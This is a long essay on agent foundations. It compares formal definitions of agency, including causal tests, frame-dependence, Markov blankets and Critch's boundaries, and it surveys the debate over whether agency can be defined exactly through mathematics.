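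Moving the boundary between agent and environment also changes what we say about the agent. Suppose a mouse always tries to go right, where there is usually cheese, but the floor is icy and it slides left on one attempt in four. If the ice is part of the environment, the mouse's action is its attempt, and it makes the best choice every time. If the ice is part of the agent, the action is where the mouse ends up, and it makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Counting the ice as part of the agent lowers its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness from 0.69 to 0.13.

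### Three conditions for agency, and a thermostat

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complained that most definitions of an agent rely on further undefined terms. One textbook, for example, counts as an agent anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which leaves us to work out what perceiving and acting are. They proposed three conditions instead:

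- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact, in a way that the environment typically does not.
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

One argument for the individuality condition is a regress. We can call a desk, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but only because the grouping is useful to us. If an agent were this sort of grouping, it would need an observer to draw its boundary. The observer is also an agent, so it would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on. A theorist can stop this regress in the same way as the regress of definitions, by leaving "boundary" undefined. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*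 (2026) repeats the argument but then models how an action begins inside a system, leaving aside how the system determines its own boundary.

Barandiaran and colleagues arrived at the asymmetry condition after rejecting two simpler ideas. An agent can't just be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the energy of the wind. Measuring which side has more statistical influence doesn't work well either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way on the way down. In simplified form, their own account starts with two equations for the state of the system, S, and the state of the environment, E:

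dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The first two equations treat both sides alike, as the loop of actions and observations does. A third equation, Δp = H(S), breaks the symmetry, where p stands for some of the conditions that govern the interaction. The system changes these conditions at certain times, as a diver's leg muscles do when they take the diver from solid ground into free fall.

Normativity excludes a tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't an attempt at anything. It also excludes planets, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Some of the cases that Barandiaran and colleagues consider show how the conditions work together:

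| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of network that would meet all three conditions. Each process in it depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Such a network is an agent if it changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. A living cell fits this definition, but the definition doesn't require life.

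An ordinary thermostat does not fit the definition of an agent. A metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heater. The thermostat changes how the heater and the room interact, so it arguably has asymmetry. But the strip and the switch don't keep each other going, since the strip would bend in the cold even without the switch. The norm isn't the thermostat's own either, because the owner chose 20 degrees and is the one who suffers if the room falls to 10.

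A larger system that contains a thermostat is harder to exclude as an agent. For example, a mountain hut might have a generator that powers an electric thermostat, which controls a heater, and the generator stops working if it freezes. Generating, switching and heating each depend on one of the other two and enable the other, and if one stops for long, they all stop. The hut keeps its own processes going by switching on the heater in cold weather, so it seems to be an agent.

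Barandiaran and colleagues answer this in a footnote by requiring that no single part be in charge of the regulation, as a controller following a fixed norm would be. The hut's thermostat is such a part. But if its set temperature drops automatically when fuel runs low, the norm depends on the state of the whole hut, and this reason for excluding the hut is much weaker. They acknowledge that the extra requirement is still hard to spell out, and they describe their definition as a proposal they may have to revise. The definition gives a clear answer for the ordinary thermostat, and for this modified hut it at least shows which requirement needs more work.

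The definition still contains general words such as "depends" and "enables", but these are easier to apply than "acts" or "perceives". We can test whether heating depends on switching by disconnecting the switch and waiting. The result can vary with how long we wait, since a cell's membrane may last a minute without repair but not a year. *A Matter of Time* (2026) builds this into the theory by treating a living system as one whose parts decay and regenerate on different timescales, so anyone who attributes agency to it has to state the timescale.

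### An experimental test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by how they would respond to a change rather than by what holds them together. On this proposal, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers reacted differently.

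They illustrate the test with the mouse on the ice. The mouse chooses left or right, its choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. So it chooses right. The experimenter then makes a series of changes, each time giving the mouse enough trials to learn about them:

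1. Put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The mouse now chooses left.
2. Put the cheese back, but alter the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. It again chooses left, because this usually takes it to the right.
3. Make the chance of cheese the same in both places, and alter the ice again. The mouse's choice no longer responds to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.
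4. Restore the link between position and cheese, but make the mouse's position independent of its choice. Moving the cheese no longer affects what it chooses, so its earlier responses depended on what its choices would bring about.

From these results, the procedure labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do as well as the real one at first, but would fail as soon as conditions changed. The test can also distinguish an end from a means, which a measure of only how well behaviour fits a goal sometimes can't.

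A causal test for agency can settle cases that an informal description leaves open. One proposal for making recommendation systems safer was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system would have no incentive to influence people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people began to react differently to recommendations. If the designers built the user model from past users' clicks, as is common, its predictions would change and so would the system's policy. By this test, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The earlier analysis might be right if the designers obtained the predictions by another method, but its diagram did not distinguish the two cases.

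A thermostat by itself fails the test. If we rewire the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed after training.

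That last verdict depends on what we count as a change of policy. Suppose a robot mouse has a fixed program that tries both ends of a corridor every morning and spends the rest of the day going wherever it found cheese. If we move the cheese, the robot adapts by the next day. We can call its policy the program, which never changes, or the day's rule, such as "go right", which the program can change each morning. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition of agency on the causal one, but count a language model as adapting when it uses the context of a conversation, even though its parameters stay the same. They still exclude the thermostat, because a thermostat cannot represent how its actions affect the room or adapt when those effects change.

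### What the test takes as given

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions, their procedure labels every decision and every goal correctly. The theorem starts with a true description of a system in which any agents are already marked, and shows that the experiments would recover those marks. It doesn't show that this is the right way to describe mice or thermostats. The assumptions include these:

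- The experimenter can set each part of the system to work in any way, and the agents find out about the changes.
- Agents make the best possible choice after every change, and never switch between equally good choices without a reason.
- Separate agents do not share a goal. If a person and a robot want exactly the same thing, the procedure counts them as one agent.

A real mouse that learns slowly could violate the assumption about best choices. An experimenter who gave it too few trials might conclude that it was no more an agent than the clockwork mouse.

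The list of variables is the most important thing the test takes as given. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the reading is either correct or not. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without the reading, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal is now the thermometer. Each answer makes some sense, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but nobody would conclude that the thermometer made a choice.

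The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common machine learning method, one program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this system has two agents, an actor that wants high ratings and a critic that wants accurate ones, while a coarser model has one agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. But they reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system as a whole isn't trying to influence its reward.

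They advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that we know how to measure and change. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The theory therefore defines "agent" but leaves open which variables a modeller should use. This is still progress, because two people who disagree about the thermometer can find out that they used different variables.

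### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account, but divide normativity into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, and argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice:

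- A boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the world. In a learning program, we can draw the line around the whole neural network or around only its last few layers, and this can change which policy is best for the agent.
- Being the source of one's actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. But to test this we need a causal model, and the result depends on the variables in it, as Kenton and colleagues showed.
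- Having a goal. We can attribute some goal to anything, even a rolling stone or a broken thermostat that always gives the same output, so we need a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- Adapting. A rule that turns left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right produces different outputs for different inputs, so we could call it adaptive. We could also call it fixed, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

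Since agency requires all four, they conclude that it also depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

The argument about boundaries is weaker than the others as an objection to Barandiaran and colleagues. They already accepted that observers can draw a line anywhere, which is why they required a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. Even if there are many ways to draw a line around a bacterium, its own processes could still single one out. To answer them, Abel and colleagues would have to show that the dependencies among processes also vary with the frame. The mountain hut example suggests that they might, since we could describe the hut's thermostat as one process or several.

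A result can also depend on a choice without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100, her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both answers are correct and precise, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another. Until someone provides one, the term "reference frame" overstates the similarity to physics.

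Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identified which statements about utility stay true when the scale changes. A theory of frames could likewise identify which statements about agency stay true when the frame changes. A bacterium might turn out to be an agent in every reasonable frame, a gas in none, and a thermostat in only some. The theory would then be exact even about the disputed cases, because it would specify what each answer depends on. But someone would first have to explain which frames are reasonable, just as preference theory needs an account of which outcomes are relevant.

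So the argument leaves room for a definition of agency, but anyone who wants an answer about the thermostat must first specify where its boundary is and which goals count. They can then give a definite answer that other people can check.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They look for a requirement in the system itself and divide systems into three classes. Class I systems respond only to their present input. Class II systems also have a memory, but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule. Class III systems change that rule through their own activity. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't claim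 that all of them are.

Their thermostat examples show how hard it is to avoid choosing a frame. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's word for on/off control. Both classifications are defensible. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. The thermostat needs no memory and belongs to Class I if we count the heater's present state as an input, but it has a memory and belongs to Class II if we count that state as part of the thermostat.

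Either way, it is not in Class III, so Kagan and colleagues can still deny that it is an agent. A thermostat that learns when its owner comes home is harder to classify. It changes its own settings, as a Class III system does. But if it always learns in the same way, we can also describe its behavior as one fixed rule applied to all its past inputs, which would put it in Class II.

### Markov blankets

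Another way to find a boundary is to look for it in the statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on its two sides statistically independent. The simplest example has three parts in a row:

outside → wall → room

Suppose the outside, the wall and the room are each either cold or warm. It is cold outside half the time, the wall matches the outside with probability 0.9, and the room matches the wall with probability 0.8. If it is cold outside, the room is cold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If it is warm outside, the probability is 0.26. So knowing the weather helps us predict the room's temperature. But once we know that the wall is cold, the room is cold with probability 0.8 whatever the weather, so learning the weather no longer improves the prediction. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket between the room and the outside.

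The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s as an aid to calculation. Anyone predicting the room's temperature from this model, for example, can ignore everything beyond the wall. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues later used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's blanket would roughly be its membrane.

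In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that this work confuses a "Pearl blanket", which is a property of a statistical model, with a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. The mathematics of Pearl blankets does not justify belief in Friston blankets without further assumptions about how the model relates to the world.

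Whether a wall is a Markov blanket between a room and the weather outside depends on the model. If we leave the wall out of the model, the blanket disappears but the wall is still there. If we keep the wall and add a draught under the door, the wall is no longer a blanket, because the weather now affects the room by another route. A Markov blanket also need not be a boundary in the sense that an organism's skin is one. If tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, then today's weather is a Markov blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's.

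Some of the replies defend the use of blankets without claiming that the mathematics is enough by itself. Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff accused Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy". In their view, a blanket in a model can represent a real boundary even if the organism does not literally have a Markov blanket. That seems right, since a line on a map can represent a coast even though the coast is not itself a line. But we know the line represents the coast because surveyors measured the coast. Someone who uses a blanket to represent a membrane likewise needs evidence about the membrane, which the statistical definition can't replace.

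Another response is to derive the blanket from how the parts of a physical system affect one another, so that it depends less on the modeller's choices. This is difficult because the channel through which two parts interact may not be a Markov blanket between them. Suppose Ann and Ben never meet and communicate only through a noticeboard, where each day's notice replaces the last. Both remember yesterday's notice. If we know only today's notice, learning what Ann remembers still helps us predict what Ben remembers. Today's notice is therefore not a Markov blanket between them, although the full history of notices would be.

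In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found a related problem in a mathematical study of a class of simple systems. The conditions that Friston's theory needs, including the one about blankets, held only for a narrow range of these systems, in which perception and action had to be symmetrical in a way that is very unusual for living things. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, made asymmetry a requirement for agency. Aguilera's result shows that we can't assume every physical boundary is also a statistical one, though it doesn't show that cells have no boundaries.

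### Critch's boundaries

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed "boundaries" as a concept for describing agents and what they want from one another. One of his informal examples is whether an employee keeps a good boundary between work and private life. He later gave a formal version, which he described as an approximate, directed Markov blanket that changes over time. It divides the world into four parts: the inside (V), the environment (E), a passive boundary through which influences enter (P), and an active boundary through which they leave (A).

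Critch then measured how far influences get around the boundary. If we write V′ for the state of V at the next moment, and likewise for the other parts, the measures for one step are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another, given whatever comes after the vertical line. Infiltration is how much the environment helps us predict the inside and its outputs beyond what we could predict from the inside and the boundary. For a perfect boundary, both measures are 0.

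A critic of agent foundations objected in 2026 that this turns a metaphor into mathematics. The critic found the informal idea useful and accepted that a formal version can be more specific, but worried that the formula gives unjustified precision to something inherently approximate. We can fairly judge this objection by looking at which questions can be settled with the formal version but not with the metaphor.

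In the noticeboard case, Ann's memory tomorrow depends on what she remembers today and what is on the board today. Given these, Ben's memory adds no information about hers, so infiltration is 0 and the board is a perfect boundary for Ann. This is the answer we want, and an ordinary Markov blanket applied to a single day does not give it. We could not have seen this difference from the metaphor, because "boundary" in the everyday sense could mean either.

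It also gives a surprising answer for the employee. Suppose there is a crisis at her office on half of all evenings, her work phone is her passive boundary, and she has switched it off. If a neighbour from the same office tells her about every crisis, and she loses sleep on exactly those nights, infiltration is 1 bit. If she loses sleep on 75% of the nights with a crisis and 25% of the others, it is about 0.19 bits. Suppose instead that the neighbour says nothing, the phone is on, and her manager sends her a hundred messages about each crisis. Infiltration is then 0, because everything reached her through the phone, even though she may sleep much worse and most people would say she has very poor boundaries.

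We could repair this by counting only messages sent during working hours as part of the passive boundary. Evening messages would then belong to the environment, and infiltration would rise. But people who argue over such boundaries disagree about whether a manager may send messages in the evening. The formula shows that we have to settle that question before we can measure anything, but it doesn't help us settle it.

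The objection about precision is therefore partly right. We can measure exactly how much crosses an approximate boundary, just as we can measure exactly how much water leaks from a bucket. But for the employee, a figure such as 0.19 bits would be much more precise than our knowledge of what belongs inside the boundary. The formula is more useful where people already agree on the variables. Suppose engineers allow a program to receive information only through one file, but the program can also tell from the computer's speed whether another program is running. The engineers can record the file, the speed and what both programs do, and estimate the infiltration. If it is above 0, they know that information is getting in by a route other than the file, even if they have never discussed what a boundary is.

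## Whether agency has an exact definition to be found

The critic's premise that people understand "goal" and "agent" only vaguely could be true for two reasons. Agency might have an exact description that nobody has found yet, as was the case for effective calculation in 1934. Or "agent" might be a word like "table", which covers a loose family of things that no exact rule defines. A theorist who leaves "agent" undefined may be on the way to finding an exact description if one exists, but would do better to study something more specific if "agent" is like "table".

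### Momentum or fitness

In 2018, Richard Ngo named a mindset he distrusted "realism about rationality." According to the overview *Something like realism about rationality*, he described it as the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley moving at 3 metres a second hits a stationary 1-kilogram trolley and sticks to it, the pair moves on at 2 metres a second, because the total momentum stays at 6. The material of the trolleys makes no difference. Biologists need the idea of fitness, which is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces, but no short equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits. Thick fur helps a fox in the snow and harms it in the desert, so the equation would have to cover the fox's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

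Ngo listed some beliefs that come naturally to a realist: that a simple framework describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal theory of decision, and that contradictory preferences are bad even for someone who avoids bad consequences. He didn't claim that all of these are false. The history of science made him optimistic about mathematics in general, but less so about intelligence, because human reasoning and neural networks are both messy. A realist could point out that people solve problems their ancestors never faced. Ngo answered that animals also sometimes thrive in new environments, and that this doesn't make fitness easier to formalise.

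Population geneticists nevertheless have an exact theory that uses fitness as an undefined term. They give each type of organism a number for its relative fitness and leave open where the number comes from. Suppose 10% of the bacteria in a dish belong to a type that leaves 1.1 descendants for every 1 that the others leave. In the next generation, this type's share is (0.1 × 1.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 10.9%. Biologists can check this by counting the bacteria. So even if agency is like fitness, a theory that leaves agency undefined could make exact predictions, as long as somebody finds something to count.

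According to the overview, people also disagree about what this dispute is about. In 2020 Ngo restated it as a disagreement over how much we can learn about the AI systems people are worried about from the limiting case of extremely high intelligence. A theory of falling that ignores air resistance works well for a stone but badly for a feather. Someone could likewise accept an exact definition of an ideal agent and still doubt that it helps us understand much about any particular machine.

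### Agency as a cluster of traits

In a later comment, Ngo wrote that we shouldn't expect agency to have a fundamental definition, any more than tables or democracy do. He recommended treating agency as a cluster of traits, asking which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, and then analyzing each trait the same way. For dangerous AI systems, the traits might include making long-term plans and pursuing things that help with almost any goal, such as money. Researchers could then ask what kind of thinking leads to these traits and what kind of training leads to that thinking.

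"Agency" may be vague in the way "democracy" is. One country holds fair elections but jails journalists, and another has a free press but lets only landowners vote. Political scientists can study elections and press freedom separately without deciding which country is more democratic. If agency is similar, the word will always be vague, but the vagueness does little harm. A theorem about systems that plan ten steps ahead is exact whether or not we call those systems agents. The vagueness is a problem only for a theorist who wants a theorem that covers all agents and nothing else.

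The researcher whom Ngo was answering preferred to look for a simple core idea of goal-directedness and adapt it to the problem at hand. The example was computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on causation, which starts from philosophers' puzzle cases but lets the exact definition depart from ordinary usage when a problem requires it. This approach is close to Carnap's explication, and it doesn't depend on agency having one true definition.

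It is hard to tell a cluster from an exact concept that nobody has found yet. Ngo pointed out that philosophers have spent centuries trying to formalise knowledge and morality. But people calculated for thousands of years without a definition of an effective method, and mathematicians found one within eight years of Hilbert and Ackermann's question. A long time without a definition is evidence that none exists only if people were looking for one. Philosophers have looked for a definition of knowledge since Plato, but mathematical work on agency is much more recent, so the lack of an agreed definition of agency is weaker evidence.

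### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo was already more hopeful in a 2022 interview for the AXRP podcast, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. People built steam engines before they had a precise concept of energy, and he hoped that they would eventually have a precise concept of intelligence too, as they now do of energy, computation and information. But he put more trust in the simple observation that bigger and faster brains do better at many things. His 2024 essay *Defining alignment research* presents how little we can say about the way neural networks function as a core obstacle to safe AI, and describes a case for research that tries to understand them in a principled way.

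By 2025 Ngo had largely changed his mind. In the discussion of Altair's essay on agent foundations, he wrote that his position was now very close to the realism he had criticised. He added that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. When a reader asked for a fuller explanation, he only linked to the closest things he had written.

Ngo gives one reason in a later post, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same patterns recur in cells, animals, companies and countries, so he thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI, and vice versa. According to another participant at a conference, he also argued there that an agent is a coalition of cooperating smaller agents, much as a company is a coalition of people.

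The claim that the same principles hold at every scale assumes that there are principles to find, so it won't persuade a sceptic without an example. A critic of scale-free theories has suggested one possible example, that an agent plans about as far ahead as the time in which competition could eliminate it. A company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. The critic thought such a theory would leave out too much, including how millions of people manage to build a country. But researchers could test the claim about planning on companies and animals. If one formula fitted both, Ngo's present view would have much better support.

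### Altair's case for working without experiments

Altair's 2025 essay is the fullest defence of studying agency mainly by mathematics. Altair relies on three claims:

- Agency is substrate-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on an agent's material.
- Researchers already have enough experience of agents. They need to understand what they know, not to collect more data.
- Computability theory shows that a subject like this can advance without experiments.

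Long division gives the same answer with a pencil, beads or transistors, so a mathematician can study it without studying beads. If agency is like this, nobody needs to examine brains or computer chips to find its laws. Waiting lines also behave alike whether they consist of shoppers or telephone calls, but someone still has to count arrivals to find out which formula applies. Altair concedes that the field isn't yet sure which substrate-independent thing agency is. By Altair's account, researchers could stop checking computation against reality once they had a definition that captured what engineers wanted. Agent foundations has no such definition yet, so its researchers have less reason to stop checking than computability theorists had.

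To support the claim about experience, Altair contrasts agents with chemistry. Everyday observations fit many theories of matter, so chemists needed experiments to choose between them. Altair thinks that decades of life among people and a lot of discussion with other researchers are enough for agents. Some experience is necessary. Archimedes could not have discovered computability theory, because nothing in his life pointed towards the idea of a computing machine. But in Altair's view, people in Charles Babbage's time could have discovered it without knowing anything about transistors, if they had thought the world depended on it.

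The anonymous critic who complained of an unjustified appearance of rigour answered that we are missing an important fact about the AI systems we care about, which is how far they behave like agents. Theories of agency describe people well in some ways and badly in others, and our experience of people may not carry over to machines. Someone who wants to be rich will probably still want it if we ask in different words, but a language model might appear to have different goals under different wordings, and we can only find out by trying them.

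Another reason Altair gave for not experimenting is that powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to create, while existing AI models don't show the phenomenon in question. The critic replied that scientists search for room-temperature superconductors though nobody has made one, and that people and current models can both be tested. If a theory of agency applied to neither, it would be odd to trust it about the first powerful machines, which may well be untidy too.

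Yet Altair also wants the theory to make predictions about current and near-future systems, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that existing models don't show the phenomenon. Perhaps Altair thinks existing models are too weak to suggest a theory but good enough to test one. If so, the dispute is mostly about timing, since Altair says there is no finished theory to test yet.

The essay also mentions cosmologists, who worked out the early history of the universe without intervening in it, and nuclear physicists, who got the first detonations mostly right. Both groups relied on measurements, though. Cosmologists measured the light of distant galaxies, and before anyone built a bomb, physicists measured how readily uranium absorbs neutrons. These cases show that people can sometimes get a dangerous or distant thing right without trying it first, but not that they can do so without data.

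### What Turing was trying to do

Altair wrote that Turing worked out computability theory to build better computers. The reader gjm doubted this and thought Turing's practical work came out of his theory. Another reader, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair replied that the original claim was only an impression. The title of Turing's paper supports dsj's account because it mentions the *Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert and Ackermann's question about a method for logic.

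Whatever his motive, Turing ran no experiments, and Altair's argument depends on that fact. But Turing had a definite question to answer, and other mathematicians could judge his definition partly by whether it answered that question. Researchers in agent foundations have many questions, but they haven't agreed on one that a good definition of agency would have to answer.

Altair uses Turing differently in a dialogue comparing agent foundations with chaos theory, published under the names Alex and Elizabeth. Altair expects that someone will publish a successful theory of agency and everyone will think "they nailed it", much as mathematicians accepted Turing's definition. Elizabeth asks whether reducing confusion is useful if it doesn't predict anything. Altair answers that it speeds up research, but admits that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. Altair also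 admits that agent foundations hasn't yet reduced anyone's confusion.

Altair's other example is the definition of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948, and here people had more to go on than a feeling of clarity. Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to give the same total when we split one question into several. Suppose a guest comes by car half the time, and by bus or train a quarter of the time each. Finding out whether the guest came by car settles one even choice, which we count as 1 bit. Half the time, this leaves another even choice, between bus and train. The total must therefore be 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. Shannon proved that, with two milder conditions, this requirement allows only one formula, apart from the choice of unit:

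H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

He also proved that no reliable code can use fewer than H binary digits per message on average. If we write 0 for car, 10 for bus and 11 for train, the average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 digits, which equals H, so no reliable code does better. The requirement about splitting questions doesn't mention codes, yet it leads to a number that engineers can check by counting digits. A set of axioms for agency would be much more convincing if it led to a quantity that people could measure independently of the axioms.

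### Forgotten failures

The anonymous critic thinks that stories like Turing's and Shannon's mislead us because people remember the short, elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the countless others that didn't. The critic also suspects that computation is unusually easy to formalise. Many other ideas make intuitive sense but have never been formalised well. Comparing agency with computation therefore assumes that agency can be formalised well too, which is the point in dispute.

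A reader called aysja replied that most experiments fail too, and that a method that rarely succeeds can be worthwhile if its successes are important enough. aysja's examples include Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines, information theory, and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", one whose pattern doesn't repeat regularly.

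The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed. That describes Einstein's theory well, and also Schrödinger's prediction, which biologists confirmed by working out the structure of DNA. But mathematicians accepted Turing's definition because of his argument and the proofs of equivalence, and no experiment would have led them to revise it. So the critic is wrong about Turing, but most of aysja's examples did depend on experiments in the end.

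The critic's better point, drawn from computation, was that a theory can be correct without being useful. In the theory of algorithms, a program that needs 10²⁰ × n steps for an input of size n counts as efficient, and one that needs 2ⁿ steps does not. But when n is 50, the "inefficient" program is over four million times faster. The theorems about both programs are true, but someone choosing between them still needs to know how large the inputs will be. Similarly, a true theorem about ideal agents could mislead us about real ones.

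### Choosing a precedent

People on each side argue from the history of some other subject, and the subject they choose largely determines what they expect:

| Precedent | How knowledge grew | What would suggest that agency is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary motion | Astronomers compared simple models with accurate observations and corrected them | A simple model fails by a measurable amount, and a correction also improves predictions about new systems |
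| Computation | Mathematicians proposed definitions and proved them equivalent | Definitions that start from different ideas agree on which systems are agents |
| Complex systems | Researchers proved some results but had to measure or simulate the rest | Theorems hold, but nobody can tell what a system will aim for without running it |
| Sociology | Researchers found local patterns but few general laws | Findings about one kind of agent keep failing for other kinds |

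When Ngo was still a sceptic, a reader argued against him with an example from astronomy. The reader imagined some early astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles, and others who said that nature was too complicated for a simple rule. The believers in circles would be wrong, but their successors would discover how planets move, because the sceptics would have nothing to work on. Ngo agreed about planets, but he thought that if the subject were human happiness or the success of new companies, the sceptics could make progress by experiment while the others wrote more and more elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

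The history of astronomy supports both of them. Johannes Kepler gave up a theory of Mars based on circles because it differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He needed both a simple theory that could be wrong and observations accurate enough to show that it was. Astronomers agreed on how to measure a planet's position, but nobody has an equally accepted way to measure how much of an agent something is, so a wrong theory of agency could last much longer.

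Mateusz Bagiński, another reader of Altair's essay, at first doubted that researchers could understand agency without experiments. The comparison with computation convinced him that they could, but he thought agency might equally be more like complex systems. His example was Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's size to the energy it uses. Since animals lose heat through their skin, one might expect energy use to grow with surface area, so that an animal 16 times as heavy would use about 6.3 times as much energy. Measurements of many species suggested a figure closer to 8. The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived that figure from the branching networks that carry blood and other supplies through a body. The mathematics explained a pattern that people had found by measuring and that few would otherwise have thought to look for.

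The definitions of agency proposed so far don't agree as the definitions of computability did. Kenton and colleagues generally exclude a system whose policy is fixed after training, while Miehling and colleagues count a language model as adapting when it uses the context of a conversation. Early disagreement doesn't rule out an exact definition. One early class of calculable functions, now called primitive recursive, also left some out, as Ackermann showed in 1928. But everyone could see that Ackermann's function was calculable, so they knew the class had to be extended to include it. People who disagree about whether a language model or a thermostat is an agent have no shared answer against which to correct their definitions.

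Expecting a single theory of agency may also be a mistake. Kaarel, a reader, described a broad field of "thinking-studies" that already includes Turing on computation, Chomsky on syntax, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability. In Kaarel's view, this field will keep adding branches without ever reaching a final theory of agents. Ngo endorsed this too, and would add game theory as a central example. It fits his earlier view of agency as a cluster, since the branches could be exact even if "agent" never gets an exact definition.

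### Attempts to test the mathematics

When a critic asked for testable predictions, the researcher Cole Wyeth offered one about language models and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

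Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over, and the other is 9 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the method gives a probability of 16/17 that the next digit is 0. But infinitely many programs fit any real data, and because of the halting problem nobody can work out in general whether a given program will ever produce the data, so people can only approximate the method.

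Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution with no extra training and only the digits in the prompt, and reported that they apparently do. Wyeth added that Peter Bloem had apparently shown that training a model first on a task like Solomonoff's improves its predictions of ordinary text. Wyeth hadn't yet looked into Bloem's work and called the overall connection "very loose".

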